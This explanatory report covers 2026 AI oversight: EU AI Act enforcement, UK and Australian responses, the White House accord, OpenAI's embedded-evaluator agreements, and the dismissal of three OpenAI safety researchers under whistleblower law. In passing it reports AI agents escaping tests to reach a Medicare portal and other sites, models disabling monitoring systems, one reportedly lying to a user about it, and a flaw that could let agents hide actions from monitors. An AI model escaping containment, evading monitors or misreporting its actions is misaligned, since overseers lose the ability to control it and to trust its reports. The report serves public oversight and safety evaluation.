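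If a developer let engineers in its Dublin office use an unreleased frontier model as a coding assistant, the Commission could reasonably argue that the developer had put the model into service in the EU. The argument would be much weaker if the developer only had researchers in California run experiments on the model.

The Commission can avoid some of this dispute by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic secure, test and monitor the models they sell in Europe. The answers may reveal a good deal about systems the companies also use for their internal models. A company could refuse to discuss a model it considered exempt, but it would risk a fine if a court disagreed.

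Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can restrict its sales there. This leverage would be weak against a developer that did not want European customers.

Politics may constrain the Commission more than geography does. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar threat, so officials may prefer binding commitments to a penalty. No public evidence shows that the tariff threat has influenced the AI Office's requests.

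### What signatories of the Code of Practice accept

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms. On 10 July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice to give companies a more detailed way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code after wide consultation. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories.

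Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. Those that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet these duties. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to writing a safety framework, reporting on their models to the AI Office and reporting incidents by set deadlines, whereas the Act itself requires incident reports "without undue delay".

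Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The Act's list of duties requires evaluations and red-teaming, but it does not expressly require outsiders to do them. The Code contains a clearer commitment to outside testing, so the AI Office can hold OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed it, to such testing more easily than a developer that did not.

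The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory could present its work under the Code as evidence of good faith, while the Commission could regard a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

### Britain's testers and its missing statute

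By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, while the Commission was still negotiating over the model. The Decoder reported that no other European authority had done so. The institute still depended on developers' cooperation for access, but developers may cooperate more readily with an organisation that can find flaws and cannot impose fines.

That arrangement is weak because a company may not provide a model before release, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a breach, British officials can ask a developer for its logs but cannot fine it for an incomplete reply. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can compel answers about a company's handling of personal data. That power would help if agents had taken British patients' records, but not if they had only defeated the controls on a test.

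The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government normally replies to such recommendations but does not have to accept them.

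A British statute could give a right of access to an institute that already has the expertise to use it. The EU, by contrast, wrote its powers into law before it had enough testers. Compulsion could make developers less open with the British institute, but a law could reduce that risk by leaving fines to a separate regulator.

### The Australian portal and the parliamentary hearing

Agents that escaped from developers' tests also reached Australian sites, according to Punto Informatico. In one case an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only later, and a parliamentary hearing followed.

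Australian law does little to ensure that a developer reports such an event promptly. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds personal information to notify affected people and the privacy regulator if someone gains access to it and serious harm is likely. An agency that has not noticed an intruder cannot report one, and the developer whose agent got in may have no duty under these rules to tell the agency. In the EU, by contrast, a developer must report a serious incident involving a model that the AI Act covers.

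Members can use a hearing to examine that delay. They can ask the company when it discovered the access, who decided when to tell the government, and what the agent did with the files. They can also ask the agency why it did not notice. Those answers go on the public record, unlike most replies to the European Commission.

Australian parliamentary committees usually have stronger formal powers than an individual member of Congress. They can summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, and either chamber can punish contempt with a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company or up to six months in prison for a person. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer. Prison is a more serious threat, but in practice only to someone in Australia. An executive in San Francisco can decline to appear, and a committee cannot readily enforce an order for logs stored in the United States.

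A committee also cannot test the model, whereas the European Commission can under Article 92. The committee has to judge a company's technical explanation from testimony and whatever records the company supplies. Australian officials can learn more from their own files, since the portal's access records may show what the agent opened even if OpenAI's account is incomplete.

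## The White House accord and outside evaluators, September to November 2026

Regulators and legislators abroad had mostly learned about the summer's incidents from the companies' own answers and reports. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The White House then announced an accord that calls for outside auditors. Neither the offers nor the accord was legally binding. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements that gave four evaluators much less access than Sam Altman had promised.

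### The promises of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An embedded evaluator works within a company and has access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

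Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-level access", in Zvi Mowshowitz's description, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access". A researcher at a developer can usually read colleagues' discussions and ask them questions, so an evaluator with the same freedom could follow up a discrepancy without first asking the company's permission.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explained why this matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the model may already have caused harm inside the company. Much of the risk depends on whether the company monitors its models and how it responds to warning signs, which an evaluator can't learn by testing a finished model. Models may also behave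 differently when they recognise a test.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles included giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since early publication could help attackers, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

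Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but cautioned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

### What the accord asks of companies

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

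Corporate finance has the same three parts. Management sets up controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. An outside auditor examines the company's accounts, and often the controls behind them, and reports to a committee of the board. A comparable control at an AI developer might require a security team's approval before agents get internet access.

The law also requires listed companies to have financial audits, and regulators can punish auditors and executives for false reports. The accord has no such legal backing. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

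An auditor and the company's own directors would therefore be the first to check compliance. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton can question companies and criticise them publicly, but the accord gives him no way to punish a signatory that breaks it.

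A company that skipped its audit would break the accord, which is not illegal in itself, but it might also break an audit law such as the one in Illinois. A false claim to have completed the audit might break consumer protection law or SB 53, but officials would need evidence that the claim was false.

The accord's main advance on the White House commitments of 2023 is its provision for an outside auditor. How much officials gain from this depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who can read the full report. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators show how much a company can narrow those terms while still calling the result an independent assessment.

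### Pauses that no official ordered

Developers also paused some of their most sensitive work. In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

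OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped a training run in which an agent had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer.

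No official ordered any of these pauses. They probably affected the companies' work more directly than any letter from Congress had, but the companies decided when to end them. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could not confirm that the paused work had stopped or judge whether the new safeguards were good enough, though an embedded evaluator with broad access could have done both.

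### Six days on site, and a separate pilot

Evaluators had seen unreleased models before the September pledges. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined participating companies' most capable internal models and received confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In June, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol through a developer interface and read the model's raw "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

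Evaluators went into OpenAI's offices as part of the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reported that the two METR researchers and their colleague from Redwood Research at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They had far more material than three people could read. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Access to every log would not have solved this problem without more time and staff.

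METR and Redwood also ran a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. They tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers and that the company's devices never left the building.

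The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI, and only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material.

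### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does.

Apollo Research published its terms the same day in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce had published its own on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the main terms of the four agreements.

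| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | No end date reported | Six weeks from early December | No end date reported |
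| Systems | Agreed models, intermediate training versions, and relevant code and data | Training versions and activity and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | No specific terms reported | Researchers approved by OpenAI | No specific terms reported |
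| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions | Findings, after redaction | A report on released models only, which can state whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

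Apollo Research has the longest fixed term and the broadest set of questions. It will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI agreed not to withhold material merely because it might look bad.

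Apollo Research faces a further restriction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, the team could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Without logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

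Transluce will not accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and plans to publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, because an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by a similar model, it could tell the company but not the public. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

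METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to Mowshowitz, asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

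Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but officials who want an independent judgement of OpenAI would have to rely more on the other three.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic made the first pledge, but OpenAI appeared to be the first company to act on one, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian report that also relays TechCrunch's reporting. If that is right, Anthropic had not announced a comparable arrangement by 16 November, so there would be no Anthropic terms to compare on scope, duration, systems, staff, redaction or publication.

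Two months after Amodei's essay, the public could judge OpenAI's performance in some detail but could hardly judge Anthropic's. This does not show that Anthropic had abandoned its pledge, since it may have been negotiating privately. An agreement that took longer but gave evaluators employee-level access could be more useful than OpenAI's pilots.

### How far the agreements fall short

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the whole programme on similar grounds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

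Slack messages matter because formal records often leave out objections and informal decisions. A safety report may record that a test went ahead, while a message from the day before shows that an engineer wanted to postpone it. An evaluator who has seen only the report may not know there was a disagreement, and so may not ask why managers overruled the engineer.

The interview rules create a similar problem. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An evaluator would most want to hear from people like the two employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring before the breach. Without OpenAI's approval, such employees could not discuss the subject with Apollo in confidence.

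Some of the harshest criticism came from the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their complaint about access.

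Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. That standard would also rule out most voluntary access, because a company that invites evaluators in can set conditions, and only a law could remove that control entirely.

OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and help establish best practices. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

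OpenAI is right that developers have not agreed on a common standard, but evaluators had already proposed some of the terms. Apollo Research published its principles in September, and METR argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Altman had also suggested measuring evaluators' access against that of employees, which OpenAI already knows.

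Security is a better reason for some of the limits. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors. That concern could justify on-site devices, screening and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival. It is a weaker reason to require OpenAI's involvement before an employee can discuss a safety concern with an evaluator the company has already screened.

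Mowshowitz accepted most of the criticism but welcomed the agreements. He considered the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's scope extremely narrow, but thought the projects were reasonable if they led to better access later.

The summer exercise supports their view. With two researchers and only some of the access an employee has, METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring that the company then said it had fixed. The terms have also improved in one respect. METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, but Apollo Research and Transluce can at least tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions weakened their conclusions. Readers will therefore have a better idea of what a favourable report leaves out.

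### Whether the agreements fulfil the accord

OpenAI said the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. The quotation does not show that, and Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. The accord may have given OpenAI another reason to finish the agreements, but it was not the original cause.

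Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements met the accord's terms. He noted that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also noted that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, METR might establish that a monitor detects dangerous behaviour without learning whether managers dismissed its alerts to meet a launch date. An auditor of internal controls would normally need to examine both.

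Transluce's full findings will go to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask for the unredacted report at their regular meetings with the nonprofit's directors, including anything in it about models that Transluce cannot discuss in public.

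## The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 and the reach of whistleblower law

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators. The company says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential and that the company's explanation was a pretext.

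Much of the public argument is about OpenAI's motive for the dismissals. In court, that motive might matter less than whom the employees spoke to, because California's whistleblower statutes protect warnings to managers and officials but not conversations with an outside safety organisation.

### The two accounts

All three worked on keeping advanced models under human control. Korbak and Balesni studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three say they had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs, or "architectures", that could be more capable but harder to understand and control.

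On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a suspected leak. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

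According to the article, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the team that investigated the breach. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Common Dreams. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ reported that the company told NPR all three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company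 also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details in public, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their work to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates.

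Each of them reports hearing a different reason, and they say OpenAI put none of the reasons in writing.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's specific comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
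| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked OpenAI to remove it, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The company had no problem with the access itself |

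OpenAI's comment on Wang makes her dismissal the hardest to understand from outside. If the access was not the problem, the company must have objected to something she did with it or to something else, and it has not explained which.

### What is documented, reported and unknown

The dismissals, the researchers' letter and OpenAI's public statements are documented, but accounts of the phone checks and the reasons given at the meetings come mostly from the researchers. OpenAI has acknowledged that Signal played some role, which supports part of their account. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

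It is still unknown what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, which written policy it believes they broke, and whether it found the source of the leak. The disappearing messages may have destroyed the best evidence either side had about whether the researchers shared secrets. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

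OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after it signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators, as Koch (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Critics emphasized this timing, but the signing cannot have prompted the investigation, because OpenAI's security team had already questioned the researchers in September.

An earlier case is just as ambiguous. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI could cite the case to show that it enforces confidentiality consistently, while critics could cite it to show that the company treats ordinary research contacts as leaks when safety staff make them.

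### The laws that could apply

Employers in California can generally dismiss people for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids it. So OpenAI did not need to prove that the three had violated a policy before dismissing them. To win a retaliation claim, the three would need a law that protected what they had done.

SB 53 protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting information to an authorized recipient if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, reports and truthful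 statements.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. This is true of reports of danger, but the law also protects an employee who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and that employee does not have to show that skipping it put lives at risk.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law. It also protects employees whose employer believes they have reported a violation to officials or may do so. But it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it leaves employers free to enforce rules that protect trade secrets.

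In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees, and it can protect a person who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. National laws put the directive into effect, so an engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office could rely on it far more easily than a researcher in San Francisco.

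### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps in American law. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this test for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. They name New York's law as an exception among state laws, which usually protect only reports of illegal conduct.

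| | SB 53 | California's general statute | EU directive with the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any law or regulation | A violation of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
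| Protected recipients | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | Government agencies, official inquiries, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The company's internal channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Federal agencies, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Who must prove the motive | The employee first, then the company | The employee first, then the company | The company, once the employee shows a report and a detriment | The employee first, then the company |
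| Main remedies | A lawsuit, urgent court orders and legal fees | A lawsuit, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation | Compensation and other relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

The federal bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to send these disputes to arbitration. SB 53 contains no such ban. Arbitration is usually private, so the public might never learn what an internal investigation had found.

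Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill was probably one of them, even though it had bipartisan support and he is a Republican himself.

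In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the protections do not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, so Grassley will lose the chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee.

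A rival package in the House could weaken the existing protections. It began as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft with some whistleblower provisions, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote and later split into 11 bills. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the main safety bill in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office said the legislation would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's employee protections, staff would have to rely on whatever Congress enacted in their place.

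### Applying the laws to the three researchers

None of the three had announced a lawsuit by the end of October. A court would have far more evidence than the public does, but the published facts show where a claim would be strong and where it would probably fail.

#### Whether they were covered

Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that SB 53 covered them. Both took part in investigating the Hugging Face breach, and monitoring a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is evading control. State officials' decision that the breach was not a critical safety incident should not matter, because coverage depends on whether an employee deals with the risk of such incidents.

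Wang's legal position depends more on her duties. Someone who writes the case for releasing a model is clearly assessing risk, but OpenAI could argue that a researcher who develops methods for such cases is not responsible for managing risk. This dispute does not arise under the general statute, which covers all employees. Both California laws apply most clearly to people who work in the state.

#### Whether an outside safety organisation is a protected recipient

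Any whistleblower claim is weakest on the question of who received the disclosures. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits, not public authorities, and nobody at either had authority over OpenAI's staff. METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation, but that did not make it a recipient covered by SB 53 or the general statute. OpenAI could admit that it dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR without admitting a violation of either law.

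The federal bill would not change this, since the only outside recipients it covers are officials. The European directive would not help much either, because a private message to a researcher is not a disclosure to the public. Federal trade secret law protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation, but not someone who gives it to an evaluator.

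The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI offer a stronger basis for a whistleblower claim than their outside contacts. According to Hindustan Times, Korbak raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni discussed his proposal on monitorable designs with a senior executive and a board member. Managers are among the people to whom employees can make protected reports, so the researchers could argue that OpenAI dismissed them for these internal warnings and used their outside contacts as a pretext.

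#### Whether the subject was serious enough

An internal warning is also protected only if it concerns a subject the law covers. Korbak's complaint about METR's access would probably not qualify for protection by itself, because no law required OpenAI to give METR any access.

The warnings about new model designs come closer to qualifying for whistleblower protection. The researchers could argue that a model nobody can monitor might carry out a serious cyberattack before its developer notices. The breach in July made that fear more reasonable. So did OpenAI's later disclosure, reported by The Hans India, that its models had twice disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that in one case Astra had reportedly lied to a user about it.

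OpenAI would answer that a design under discussion is not yet a danger, let alone a specific one that could kill more than 50 people, and a judge might agree. The researchers would need only reasonable cause for their belief, but they would still have to connect a choice of architecture to a disaster on that scale. Under the federal bill they would not have to meet the casualty threshold, but they would have to show that the danger was specific.

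The researchers would have a much easier case if one of them had told a manager that OpenAI was violating SB 53. In September the Midas Project accused the company of omitting assessments that its published framework required. Both California laws would have protected an employee who made the same complaint internally, because the employee would have been reporting a suspected violation. Nothing in the researchers' letter suggests that any of them did.

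#### Who must prove the motive

If the researchers showed that they had made a protected report, they would have to prove that it contributed to their dismissal, but not that it was the only or main reason. If they did, OpenAI would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The timing helps both Balesni and OpenAI. Balesni had helped write his proposal by August, and OpenAI dismissed him within about two months. California law presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report under the general statute, although the employer can rebut the presumption. OpenAI would point out that its investigation followed a press leak, which gave it a reason to act unrelated to the proposal.

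A comparison with other staff would reveal more than the dates. If some of the others OpenAI questioned in the same investigation had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the three could argue that the company had singled them out for their views. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if the company dismissed everyone who broke the same rule, including people who had never raised a safety concern.

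The lack of written reasons would make OpenAI's task harder, but the company could still produce the investigation file in court, and it had no obligation to publish the file in October. A company also has legitimate reasons to say little about former employees, including their privacy and the risk of a defamation claim. The researchers weakened the privacy argument when they invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

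### The letter from House Democrats

As soon as the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. In a letter to Altman on 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats more cautiously called the three "apparent whistleblowers".

The letter contains 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November, according to Constantin. The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer to that last question could provide the comparison a court would want.

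They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could go further than the statutes if it covered outside evaluators. But no statute would back it, and OpenAI could still argue that a particular employee had mishandled secrets and was not a whistleblower. The company already says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, so a promise in those words would change nothing.

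No reply from OpenAI has become public. When the company answered Casar's August letter, his office posted the reply within two days (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), so he may not have received one this time. OpenAI could also have answered in confidence, since the questions concerned individual employees.

Casar will have more powerful allies in January, when the new Democratic majorities gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the policy OpenAI applied, the investigators' report and any notes of the dismissal meetings. It would have to find time for this among other priorities. The late November statements that Hendrix and Jackson collected are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia, and by then Casar was also pressing for an investigation of Google.

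### Secrecy and the willingness to speak

OpenAI has safety reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. A rival or a hostile government that learned how a frontier model worked could build one without the same safeguards. Weeks before the Signal chats became public, police arrested a man accused of bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI, Free Press Journal reported. William Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that the company's internal controls were too weak, and a company that takes such criticism seriously will watch its staff more closely.

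Disappearing messages make that harder, because the company cannot check afterwards what someone revealed. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is also true, since a stolen phone reveals less if its messages are gone. Both positions are reasonable. A clear rule about which app to use with METR would have avoided the conflict, but the researchers say OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation.

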